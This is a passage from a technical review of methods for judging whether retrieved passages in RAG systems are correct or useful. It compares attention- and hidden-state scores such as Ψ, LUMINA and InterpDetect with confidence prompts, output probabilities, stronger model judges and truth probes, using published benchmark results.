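The third case is the most worrying for anyone who wants to filter retrieved text. A model that copies a false passage has relied heavily on its context, so it should have a high ECS and perhaps a low PKS. A filter that keeps passages with these scores would keep the one that misled the model, and measuring use more accurately would make that more likely.

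Ψ was nevertheless higher for the correct passage than for the incorrect one in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, though this may not hold in other datasets. One possible cause is conflict between the false passage and the model's memory. If the passage supports "Thanet" but the model's weights favour "Sheppey", the feed-forward layers may change the prediction more, which would raise PKS and lower Ψ. A false passage about something the model had never learned would not cause this conflict.

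### Generated or reference tokens

It matters whether the scores describe the model's own answer or the correct one. Liu and colleagues seem to compute ECS and PKS on the model's own answer, since they refer to "output tokens" and to averaging over a multi-token generation. They also test a version based on log-probabilities, which explicitly uses the tokens of the correct answer.

This wording suggests that Ψ uses generated tokens. If so, it could run in a deployed system, unlike the log-probability version, which is only a reference point.

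A drawback of having the model write its own answers is that ΔΨ compares scores for two different answers. With the correct passage the model might write "Sheppey", and with the incorrect one "Thanet". The method compares each name with the passage it came from, and both may fit well. With reference tokens, it would compare "Sheppey" with both passages. The incorrect passage doesn't contain that name, so the ECS would probably be lower there, making the passages much easier to tell apart. The good results for Ψ are therefore more impressive if the model did produce its own answer each time.

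Generated answers may also differ in form. A refusal such as "I don't know" contains few words that resemble any passage, so its ECS is likely to be low. Refusals could therefore account for some of the difference in ECS between a correct and an irrelevant passage. The scores can be computed only after the model has answered, so ranking 20 passages this way requires 20 separate answers.

### Models without full attention

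Liu and colleagues could not compute ECS for Gemma 2 9B because every other layer uses sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens. They concluded that ECS could not correctly track the most attended context tokens in such layers, and they left the model out of the passage comparisons.

The other half of Gemma's layers attend to the whole prompt, so one could in principle average ECS over those alone, but the result would not be directly comparable with scores from other models. The problem affects any method that requires a complete set of attention weights. Probes and the logit lens avoid it because they need only hidden states. Liu and colleagues also left out Llama 2 13B, but because of the computation required.

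### LUMINA

Yeh, Li and Mallick object that choosing ReDeEP's heads and layers requires tuning that may not carry over to other models and datasets. They also object that nobody had checked whether its scores measure use of the passage and of memory or only correlate with hallucination. They apply the same objections to *SEReDeEP* (2025), which keeps ReDeEP's overall structure but bases both measurements on semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. SEReDeEP relates the entropy of an answer token to that of the context tokens it attended to, and treats the change in entropy across a feed-forward layer as the sign that the model is using memory.

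LUMINA, their own method, measures use of the passage by swapping it. The model processes the same question and the same answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once with random ones. At each answer token this gives two distributions over the next word, P and Q. If they are far apart, the passage must have influenced the prediction. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

E = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u, v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u, v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u, v)

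Each sum runs over all pairs of words u and v, and k(u, v) = ½(1 + cosine similarity of their embeddings). With this k, and with word vectors scaled to length 1, the formula simplifies to half the squared distance between the average word vector under P and the average under Q. For example, if the model were certain of "Sheppey" with the retrieved passage and certain of "Thanet" with a random one, and the two names had a cosine similarity of 0.6, E would be 0.4. A switch between near-synonyms would give a much smaller value. In practice, LUMINA uses only the 100 most probable words.

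E measures use of the passage more directly than ECS, because it is based on changing the passage and observing the effect. It still has limitations. If the model would write "Sheppey" with any passage, E is close to zero even when the retrieved passage is correct. Both runs also include the answer written so far, so once the first piece of "Sheppey" is in place, the model may complete the word regardless of what the passage contains.

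For memory, LUMINA tracks how late the model settles on its next word. Let p(l) be the probability that the logit lens gives at layer l to the word that ends up most probable, L the number of layers, and H(l) the entropy of the distribution at layer l. The "information processing rate" is

R = Σ l · (1 − min(p(l)/p(L), 1)) / Σ (l / H(l)), summed over layers 1 to L − 1

The rate is high when the final word is still improbable in late layers, which makes the numerator large, and when the intermediate distributions are uncertain, which makes the denominator small. In a four-layer model, if p(l)/p(L) is 0, 0.5 and 1 at the first three layers, with entropies of 2, 2 and 1, the rate is 2/4.5, or 0.44. If the ratios are 0, 0 and 0.5 and every entropy is 2, the rate is 4.5/3, or 1.5. If the generated word isn't the most probable one, LUMINA scales the rate down by the ratio of their probabilities.

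The hallucination score is simply half of R minus half of E, averaged over the answer. There are no heads or layers to choose.

Yeh and colleagues then tested whether the measurements behave as they should. E was higher and R was lower with passages than without them. E was higher for summaries than for answers to questions, and R was higher for text written from structured data than for summaries. All four differences were statistically significant in all four models.

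With more than 65,000 tokens in the tests, however, even slight differences become statistically significant. Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a valid measure. A model without a passage is usually less certain as well as more dependent on memory, and an uncertain model may also settle late, so the tests don't show whether R reflects dependence on memory or uncertainty.

These are the AUCs for detecting hallucinations on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia text. The last column shows results for entropy adjusted for answer length, which can be computed without swapping the passage or using intermediate layers.

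| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: LUMINA | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: LUMINA | HalluRAG: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.677 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.750 | 0.745 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

LUMINA's gains on RAGTruth are modest, and ReDeEP is marginally ahead on Llama 3 8B. The HalluRAG results look much better, but the published precision and recall are consistent with a test set of only 79 answers per model, with 20, 12 and 10 hallucinations across the three models. A few answers could therefore change those AUCs noticeably. For Llama 2 7B, plain entropy did almost as well as LUMINA.

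LUMINA runs the model twice but was still slightly faster than ReDeEP, taking 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per answer compared with ReDeEP's 0.7 to 1.2. LUMINA doesn't have to store the attention weights of every layer.

Like ReDeEP, LUMINA assumes that the retrieved passages are correct and sufficient. Yeh and colleagues relaxed this assumption by deleting up to 30% of the passages' sentences, which made little difference except for Llama 2 13B. They didn't insert false sentences. An answer copied from a persuasive false passage would probably count as well grounded, because swapping that passage for a random one should change the prediction a lot.

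Vague or irrelevant documents caused a different error. The model either declined to answer or answered from its own knowledge, and LUMINA flagged these responses as hallucinations because E was low and R was high, although people had not marked them as such. When GPT-5 classified 50 false alarms, it attributed 24% to poor documents and 32% to mistakes in the dataset's labels. The false alarms from poor documents would count as successes for someone who wants to judge passages, because the score responded to unhelpful text.

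### InterpDetect

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept ECS and PKS but did not select heads in advance. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, they did not find the correlation between copying heads and ECS seen in Llama 2. ReDeEP's rule for picking heads may therefore not apply to other model families.

They instead used a classifier to find the useful heads and layers. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so every sentence of an answer has 448 ECS values and 28 PKS values. Removing features that largely duplicated others left 341 features. They used the chunk version of ECS, so a separate embedding model again computed the similarities.

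Tan and colleagues used questions about the financial reports of large US companies. An automatic tool labelled the hallucinated spans in the answers, and they kept an answer only if at least one of two language models agreed with its labels. This left 1,852 of 3,000 answers, split into 7,799 sentences. A support vector classifier did best among the four types they tried. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the classifier flagged any of its sentences.

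The table compares results for answers that Qwen3-0.6B wrote itself and answers from GPT-4.1 mini. RAGAS breaks an answer into claims and has a language model, here GPT-4.1, check them against the passage.

| Detector | Qwen answers: precision | Qwen answers: recall | Qwen answers: F1 | GPT-4.1 mini answers: precision | GPT-4.1 mini answers: recall | GPT-4.1 mini answers: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
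| InterpDetect | 63.9% | 89.8% | 74.7% | 62.9% | 94.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 93.0% | 84.4% | 91.7% | 66.3% | 76.9% |
| RAGAS | 68.5% | 89.8% | 77.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% | 76.2% |

InterpDetect came close to much larger systems on the GPT-4.1 mini answers, but mainly by flagging a lot of them. More than a third of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. Flagging many answers can still produce a high F1 score. If 60% of answers were hallucinated, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 75%. Tan and colleagues suspect that unreliable labels in the training data made the classifier flag too many answers. It was also slow for such a small model, taking about 42 seconds per example on a single graphics processor, because it computes the scores for all heads and layers.

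For GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the scores can only reflect how Qwen processes the finished text next to the passage, not how GPT-4.1 mini produced it. LUMINA's broader test also used one model to check another's answers, and Llama 2 7B detected hallucinations in Llama 3 8B's answers at least as well as Llama 3 8B did.

This lets an operator use a small open model to check answers from a commercial model whose internals are hidden. But it also weakens the claim that the scores show which source the answering model drew on. Much of the signal seems to come from how well the answer fits the passage, and an answer copied from a false passage fits it very well.

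## Internal scores compared with asking the model

An operator could ask the model whether a passage helps. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with Ψ, their score based on attention and feed-forward activity. They gave four models correct, incorrect and irrelevant passages for TriviaQA questions and asked for each model's confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

Liu and colleagues worded the request in two ways. In one version, the model rated its ability to answer the question correctly but did not answer it. In the other, it answered first and then rated its confidence in that answer. They defined the gain from a passage C as the change in confidence that it produced:

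Ω(Q, C) = Conf(Q, C) − Conf(Q)

Subtracting one passage's gain from the other's cancels Conf(Q), so the comparison depends only on two confidence ratings. The table shows how often each method scored the correct passage higher than the other. The log-likelihood rows use the right answer and are only for reference.

| Correct passage against | Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Average |
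|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Confidence, after answering | 19.7% | 10.9% | 32.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% |
| Incorrect | Confidence, without answering | 20.8% | 11.3% | 30.0% | 23.6% | 21.4% |
| Incorrect | Ψ | 85.5% | 70.2% | 85.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| Incorrect | Log-likelihood of right answer | 83.9% | 89.5% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Irrelevant | Confidence, after answering | 83.2% | 39.7% | 52.2% | 88.5% | 65.9% |
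| Irrelevant | Confidence, without answering | 93.6% | 68.4% | 79.9% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Irrelevant | Ψ | 86.3% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 70.6% | 84.3% |
| Irrelevant | Log-likelihood of right answer | 76.7% | 74.7% | 74.5% | 80.6% | 76.6% |

When correct passages were compared with incorrect ones, Ψ performed nearly as well as the log-likelihood of the right answer, while the confidence ratings were higher for the correct passage only about a fifth of the time. When correct passages were compared with irrelevant ones, the methods performed much more similarly. Prompting beat Ψ for Llama 3 8B, which reached 93.6% when it gave no answer, and for Qwen 2.5 3B, which reached 88.5% when it answered first.

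Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's wrong answer can distort its later rating. This would explain why answering before rating gave worse results on average against irrelevant passages, but it doesn't fit Qwen 2.5 3B, which showed the opposite pattern.

Ψ also did better than the log-likelihood against irrelevant passages, although it is meant to approximate the gain in log-likelihood. On some questions, it must have scored the correct passage higher even though that passage did not make the right answer more probable. Ψ may depend on how closely the answer resembles the passage, since an answer about Kent will rarely resemble a passage about umbrellas. The averages don't show how often the two measures agree on individual questions, which could be as low as 64% of the time against incorrect passages.

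### Ties between confidence ratings

Liu and colleagues counted a comparison as a success only if the difference in scores was greater than zero. Ψ varies continuously, so two passages will almost never have the same value. Confidence ratings are whole numbers and can tie, and a rating of 95 for both passages counts as a failure. A model that always gave the same number would score 0%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

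Suppose a model rates 100 pairs of passages, each with one correct and one false passage. It rates both passages equally in 60 pairs, the correct one higher in 22 and the false one higher in 18. If ties earn no credit, the model scores 22%, which looks like a strong preference for false passages. If ties earn half credit, as in the usual calculation of AUC, it scores 22 + 30 = 52%, slightly better than guessing.

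The published results don't separate ties from losses, but they do limit how much ties can matter. If w is the share of wins, the half-credit score is highest when every other pair is a tie:

w + (1 − w)/2

For the better of the two prompts, w is 21.4%, so the half-credit score is at most 60.7%. That is well below the 79.2% for Ψ, and the same is true for each of the four models. Ψ therefore separated correct from incorrect passages better than these prompts did, but its average lead could be as small as 18 points instead of 58.

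How ties are scored could reverse the result for the comparison with irrelevant passages. Giving ties half credit could raise the figure for the prompt without an answer from 78.6% to as much as 89.3%, above the 84.3% for Ψ.

Ties are still a practical drawback, because a system can't choose between two passages with equal ratings. Asking the model several times and averaging its ratings might break many ties, but would take more computation.

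Liu and colleagues also used confidence ratings to predict whether a model's answer was right when it received no passage. They measured this with AUC, which is less affected by tied ratings. On TriviaQA, the ratings' average AUC across six models was 0.64 when the model answered before rating its confidence and 0.62 when it didn't, compared with 0.81 for the classifier based on the logit lens. For Llama 3 8B, however, the rating it gave after answering did almost as well as the classifier (0.783 against 0.790). On the multiple-choice set MMLU, no rating had an AUC above 0.63, while the classifier's ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. The classifier probably did better partly because it learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the prompts included none.

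### Confidence in an answer and the truth of a passage

The prompts have another weakness as a test of passages, because they ask how confident the model is about answering, not whether the passage is true. They also tell the model to answer using the context, so a model that reads that Thanet is the second largest island and answers "Thanet" has followed the instruction and may reasonably report high confidence.

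Liu and colleagues expected an incorrect passage to raise a model's confidence less than a correct one, especially if the model could detect the contradiction. The models they tested often couldn't, because they hadn't learned the right answer.

A convincing false passage can raise a model's rating of a false claim even when the prompt asks about truth. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the credibility of false news claims from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with persuasive fabricated evidence. Less refined evidence from an earlier method lowered the rating to 1.72. Rejecting crude fabrications may therefore not protect a model from more polished ones. The incorrect passages in the TriviaQA test are real documents with only the answer changed, so they probably contain few obvious signs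 of fabrication.

Other prompts ask about false information more directly. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), a paper on false medical evidence, tells a model to act as a skeptical inspector and decide whether a text contains false or implausible claims. Repeating the TriviaQA comparison with a prompt like this would show how much of Ψ's lead comes from the wording of the confidence prompts.

### Direct questions about the passage

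Zeng and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 whether a passage was helpful for answering a question and whether it agreed with the model's internal beliefs. They tried a plain question, a question preceded by worked examples, and an instruction to think step by step.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Self-RAG, a method of fine-tuning a model to generate special markers that indicate whether it should retrieve text and whether a retrieved passage is relevant. The model is trained to make these judgements, but it still expresses them in its output. Self-RAG has no marker for contradiction, so they could not test it on the contradiction task.

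The table gives the accuracy of these methods and of three scores based on output probabilities. Half the passages in each test were good, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Method | Helpful? (model can't answer unaided) | Helpful? (model can answer unaided) | Agrees with memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Question with examples | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
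| Self-RAG | 0.63 | 0.60 | – |
| Lowest token probability | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average token probability | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Most of the errors came from accepting bad passages. On questions the model couldn't answer unaided, it accepted 97% of helpful passages when asked the plain question, but also about 87% of unhelpful ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of unhelpful passages it accepted to about 58%. Self-RAG accepted between 70% and 80% of unhelpful passages, so its special training helped less than asking an ordinary model to reason first.

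The results for contradiction were worse. With all three prompts, the model classed at least 95% of contradictory passages as agreeing with its beliefs. The two longer prompts scored below 0.50 because they also led the model to reject about a fifth of the passages that did agree.

The hidden-state classifiers did much better on the same tasks, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to prompting. The contradiction prompts contain the passage but not the question, so they don't indicate which of the model's beliefs are relevant, while the classifiers used hidden states from prompts that included both. The classifiers were also trained on more than a hundred labelled pairs, while the prompt with examples had only three short, obvious cases. Its one contradictory example, that the Earth is flat and sits on the back of a giant turtle, does little to show the model how to recognize a plausible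 error about a minor fact.

Even so, a prompt that accepts nearly every contradictory passage is useless as a filter. Adding the question to the prompt might improve it, but Zeng and colleagues did not test that.

### Output probabilities

Zeng and colleagues computed the probability scores in the table from the tokens of the model's answer, so the model didn't have to state a judgement. They accepted a passage if the score suggested enough confidence. The scores were the lowest token probability, the average token probability and perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probabilities to its own output.

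The scores weakly predicted helpfulness, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.64. On the contradiction task, the AUCs were 0.39 for the lowest probability, 0.34 for the average and 0.33 for perplexity. Guessing would give 0.5, and an AUC of 0.33 means the score ranked the contradictory passage above the agreeing one about two times in three. Zeng and colleagues, however, take these three AUCs as evidence of minimal differences between the two groups.

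The signal was therefore present but reversed, since the model tended to be more confident in its output after reading a contradictory passage. Treating high confidence as a sign of contradiction would give AUCs of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.67, at least as good as most of those for helpfulness. The accuracies in the table are exactly 0.50 because Zeng and colleagues always treated high confidence as a sign of a good passage, so the best available threshold was one that accepted every passage.

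Reversing the score is impractical, however, because high confidence indicated a helpful passage in one test and a contradictory passage in the other, and an operator who sees a confident answer doesn't know which case applies. This difference between the tests also fits Yigit-Sert's finding that wrong answers sounded more definite when the passages were false.

Output probabilities are more informative when the right answer is available. Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, uses them to define Normalized Context Utilization (NCU). Let S be the average negative log-probability of the right answer's tokens, so that a low S means the model finds the answer probable. S₀ is the value without a passage and S₁ the value with one. Then

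NCU = (S₀ − S₁) / (S₀ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Or sets negative results to 0 and caps the score at 1.

The numerator is the contextual log-likelihood gain per token, and the denominator is the largest possible gain. In the earlier Kent example, the right answer had a probability of 0.20 without a passage and 0.80 with a correct one. The gain is 1.39 out of a possible 1.61, so the NCU is 0.86. The incorrect passage lowered the probability to 0.02, which makes the ratio −1.43. Negative ratios are set to 0, so the NCU is 0. A passage that changed nothing would also score 0, so we can't use NCU to tell a harmful passage from a useless one.

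Without the lower limit, the ratio becomes unstable when the answer's probability is already close to 1 before a passage is added. If adding a passage lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.999 to 0.5, the ratio is about −685. For GPT-4o mini, the average without the limit was −7,779, which Or attributes to dividing by values close to zero.

Or tested four models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, using correct passages and copies with a fabricated name in place of the answer. The percentages below show how often the right answer's average token probability exceeded 0.05.

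| Model | No passage | Correct passage | Altered passage | NCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 95.9% | 34.9% | 0.864 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.9% | 92.3% | 33.1% | 0.864 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.9% | 91.8% | 42.5% | 0.868 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.0% | 90.1% | 47.1% | 0.777 |

Or concludes that small models use context as well as much larger ones, and that GPT-4o mini overrode the altered passage in nearly half the cases. The probability threshold is too low to support the claim about GPT-4o mini. The right answer can pass it with a probability of 0.06 while the fabricated name has a probability of 0.90, and the model would then output the fabricated name. The altered passages also contain synthetic names, and Or acknowledges that larger models may recognise these as implausible.

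The study treats following the passage as the desired behaviour, so it counts resistance to a false passage as a weakness. Computing NCU, like computing the log-likelihood gain, requires knowing the right answer, so it can be used to compare models on a test set but not to judge new passages.

### Stronger models as judges

Zeng et al. and Liu et al. tested only small models as judges. *Sufficient Context* shows that a larger model can judge some properties of a passage much better. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the retrieved text that Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma then used to answer questions.

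The judge had to decide whether a context was sufficient, meaning it contained enough information to support a plausible answer. Gemini agreed with human labels on 93.0% of 115 difficult cases when given one worked example, and on 87.0% without it. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 93.0% result runs from about 87% to 96%.

Gemini also did better than two methods that had access to the right answer. A fine-tuned model that checked whether the context supported that answer was 82.6% accurate, and searching the context for the answer's text was 80.9% accurate. FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge that is cheaper to run, was 87.8% accurate without access to the right answer.

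These figures are far above Mistral's 0.55 to 0.68 on helpfulness, though the passages and definitions differ. A sufficient context may still support a wrong answer, so the figures don't show that Gemini can recognise false passages. For example, the false sentence about Thanet being the second largest island is sufficient under this definition, and a perfect judge of sufficiency would accept it.

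The leading models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, partly because they could answer some questions without the context. *Sufficient Context* therefore combined FLAMe's label with the answering model's own confidence to predict errors.

For open models, the researchers estimated confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether each was correct. This gives a much finer scale than a single rating and should produce fewer ties. When Gemma answered only its most reliable HotpotQA questions, adding the label raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points over confidence alone. On Musique, another set of multi-step questions, the label did not help Gemma.

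Direct questions about truth remain harder, at least when the model can't look anything up. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) tested models on sentences in which a language model had replaced a fact, such as a person's birthplace, with a plausible alternative. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 23% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58% when it reasoned first. Llama 3.1 70B caught 52% and 69%. Both models were usually right when they called a sentence false, so their main error was again accepting false sentences as true.

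*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with passages that were true but did not apply to the question. For example, a passage might give California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question asks for the wage on 1 January 2015. Six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, judged their own context and recognised only 62.4% of these passages as inapplicable, even though each passage stated its date, place or subject.

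The models still chose the wrong answer suggested by a passage on 20.3% of the questions where they had correctly judged that passage inapplicable. They made this judgement in a separate prompt, so they did not have it when they answered. Adding the judgement to the answering prompt, or removing the passage, might avoid some of these errors.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain. This roughly halved the errors from inapplicable passages, but mainly because the models abstained far more often. It also lowered accuracy when the prompt contained a correct passage.

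Stronger judges often have information that a deployed system lacks. Yeh and Li gave GPT-5 the list of accepted answers when it sorted passages for their study of hidden states. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two leading models from 2026, to check whether their test items were supported by the original sources and met other criteria. A human reviewer removed only 64 of the 266 items that at least one model flagged, but this screening was deliberately cautious and did not test the models' accuracy.

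The results favour Ψ over a small model's confidence in its own answer. None of these studies compared Ψ with a much stronger judge on the same passages, so they don't show whether it would beat a 2026 frontier model that receives the question and the passage and checks the claim directly.

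## What an internal signal can say about truth

Liu and colleagues found that Ψ ranked the correct passage above the incorrect one in 79% of comparisons on TriviaQA. The formula for Ψ has no term for truth, so Ψ must have measured something that correlated with truth in that test. Similarly, a trained classifier will work on new passages only if whatever separated its training examples still correlates with truth in those passages.

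### Agreement with memory

A model that has learned "Sheppey" as the answer to the Kent question may process a passage about Thanet differently because the passage conflicts with its memory. But a model's memory can be false or out of date. If it learned the name of a prime minister who has since left office, an accurate passage naming the successor conflicts with its memory in the same way.

The table shows what would happen if a system detected such conflicts perfectly and discarded every conflicting passage.

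| Model's memory | Passage | Conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Keeps a correct passage |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Discards a false passage |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Discards a true correction |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same error | No | Keeps a false passage |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different error | Yes | Discards a false passage, but leaves the model with its own error |

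If the model has no memorized answer, the passage has nothing to conflict with. Zeng and colleagues thought outside sources might be necessary in this case.

The value of a conflict signal therefore depends on how often the model and the passages are right. Let m be the share of questions that the model answers correctly from memory, and r the share of passages that are right. Suppose the two are independent and a wrong passage never repeats the model's own error. A conflict then occurs unless both are right, and the chance that a conflicting passage is right is

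r(1 − m) / (1 − rm)

If m is 0.6 and r is 0.9, this is 0.36/0.46, or 78%, so the system would mostly be discarding true corrections. If only half the passages are right, it falls to 29%. If m is 1, it is zero, and the passage is false in every conflict.

In the contradiction test by Zeng and colleagues, m was 1. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) checks whether models mention a conflict in their answers or reasoning. It similarly keeps only questions that every model repeatedly answers correctly, and then supplies text that supports a wrong option.

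*Task Matters* (2025) separates disagreement from falsehood by using questions with two or more acceptable answers. It finds the answer a model gives consistently across paraphrased prompts, then generates statements that contradict that answer. A detector that worked on this data would be detecting disagreement, since neither answer is false.

### Why a conflict doesn't show which source is right

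The strength of a conflict is different from evidence about how to resolve it. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, make this distinction with Bayes' rule. When a passage and the model's memory conflict, the odds that the passage is the right one are given by

log odds = log(prior odds) + log [P(E | passage right) / P(E | memory right)]

where E is any evidence, such as an internal signal. The prior odds describe how often passages are right compared with memory when the two conflict in a particular system. Suppose passages are right three times as often. If the signal is equally likely in both cases, the last term is log 1 = 0, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

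Pham and Tran apply this to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's next-word distributions with and without context. This divergence is symmetric, so a passage that moves the model from "Sheppey" to "Thanet" can score the same as one that moves it from "Thanet" to "Sheppey". The divergence could still be useful if models are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, because helpful and harmful passages could then produce divergences of different sizes.

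GRACE, the benchmark used to test this, repeats each question with different sets of facts from the Wikidata database. The facts can be correct, lack a necessary link, lead to a wrong answer, or include both right and wrong links. The model's memory is the same each time, so any difference comes from the context.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence averaged 0.069 higher with the wrong facts than with the correct ones. Among the wrong contexts, it averaged 0.375 when the model could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 when it could not, a difference well within sampling error. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both averages were 0.169. The divergence therefore helped to detect wrong context, but not to tell whether the model could answer correctly from memory.

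This comparison uses only wrong contexts, so it doesn't directly compare a falsehood with a true correction. The Llama figures also cover only the first answer token, and only for the 52% to 59% of outputs that began with a name.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) reports a related pattern. It plots cases by how closely the passage matches the topic and how well it agrees with the model on facts. Cases where a passage corrected the model's wrong answer fall in the same region as cases where the model resisted misinformation. In both, the passage is on topic but disagrees with the model on facts, though the model should accept the passage only in the first.

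### Confidence in memory as further evidence

To resolve a conflict between sources, a system needs separate evidence about each one. *Seeing through the Conflict* adds a score for whether the model can answer the question without retrieved context. The score was higher in successful cases than when the model stayed wrong or was misled. Correctness probes that use only the question could serve the same purpose, since a passage that contradicts a reliable memory is more likely to be false.

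This evidence is weakest when a model is confidently wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors with little connection to the subject from errors that arise from a strong but misleading association, such as naming the city where a person became famous as their birthplace. The second kind involves much the same recall process as true facts, and for a LLaMA model, existing detectors identified these errors with an AUC of only about 0.48 to 0.69. The study concludes that internal states mainly reflect recall rather than truth.

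Outdated facts could cause the same difficulty. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes tests that measure how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, based on the expectation that models are visibly uncertain about facts that change. It concludes that researchers still need better measures of contradictions within a model's memory.

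Researchers also need to get the model's answer from memory before showing it the passage. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) prompts the model for its own answer while the context is visible, and notes that this answer is not context-free. If the passage has influenced that answer, a real conflict between memory and the passage can look like agreement.

Agreement with memory probably doesn't explain all of Ψ's success. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 55.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage, while Ψ ranked the correct passage above the incorrect one 85.2% of the time. If both figures cover the same questions, Ψ must have ranked the passages correctly for at least about two-thirds of the questions the model got wrong (29.4 of the remaining 44.2 percentage points). For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives a minimum of 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

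Partial knowledge could still explain some of this. A model that would answer "Isle of Wight" without context may nevertheless assign a higher probability to "Sheppey" than to "Thanet". An easy first test would be to report Ψ separately for questions the model can answer and questions it cannot.

### Probes for truth

A more direct approach is to train a probe on true and false statements and use it to judge claims. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how the output of such probes changes when other statements come before the claim. The experiments used four models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, with data that included school science questions.

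One of the probes, trained on Llama 2 7B without any preceding statements, gave the science answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting statements and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones, which is reasonable if the statements are true. But strings of random characters changed the output about as much as relevant statements did, and unrelated statements changed it about 90% as much. Training on examples with preceding statements reduced both effects to between 50% and 60% of the effect of relevant statements.

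The same study also compared a model before and after instruction tuning. In its later layers, the tuned version was more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflicted with its own evaluation. This is a serious problem for RAG, because a false passage may cause the probe to classify the passage's claims as true. An operator could instead probe each claim without the passage, but the result would depend on what the model retained from training.

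### Traces of how researchers made the passages

False passages in experiments often come from a different process than true ones. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists the common methods as substituting names, making adversarial edits, injecting misinformation and generating text with a model. Each can leave traces that natural errors lack.

In the TriviaQA test, GPT-4o edited every incorrect passage, while short correct ones kept their original wording. Replacing a name can also make a passage inconsistent. For example, an edited passage might call Thanet the second largest island and still mention Sheerness, a town on Sheppey. A source that was mistaken from the start might not contain such an inconsistency.

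The false passages that Zeng and colleagues added to a search collection differed from the rest in more than accuracy. For Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 wrote the false passages, and the researchers kept them whole but cut Wikipedia into 100-word pieces. They had trained their classifiers on other data, which made it harder for the classifiers to learn these differences, but the scores could still respond to length or style.

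The size of the error matters too. *When to Trust Context* (2025) alters answers at four levels, from subtle to blatant. One of its moderate changes moves the date of an Iranian census from 2006 to 1966. Wu and colleagues found that models accept small errors more readily than large ones, so a signal that works at one level may not work at another.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six hallucination datasets, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers had an AUC of 0.98 without access to a model. The baseline's score explained 81% of the variation in hallucination detectors' AUCs across the four datasets, compared with 8% across the other two. Detectors could therefore have used wording as a shortcut, though the baseline results don't show that every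 detector did.

Schouten and colleagues found a shortcut in SNLI, a dataset of paired sentences in which one may support or contradict the other. A probe that did not respond to the first sentence was still 63% accurate, because the wording of the second gives clues to the label.

Several controls would help to separate truth from traces of construction:

- Train a classifier on the passage text alone, without the question or any hidden states. If it can identify the false passages, the dataset contains a shortcut.
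- Have the same model rewrite the correct passages without changing their facts.
- Exchange answers between pairs of questions, so that each name appears equally often in true and false passages.
- Test on errors that people made, such as mistakes in old versions of a web page.

This objection applies less to the results on relevance. The irrelevant passages in the TriviaQA test were correct passages for other questions, so editing traces can't explain why Ψ ranked them lower. The probe from Jin and colleagues was also nearly useless without the question, which a difference in style alone would not explain.

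### Comparing two passages or judging one

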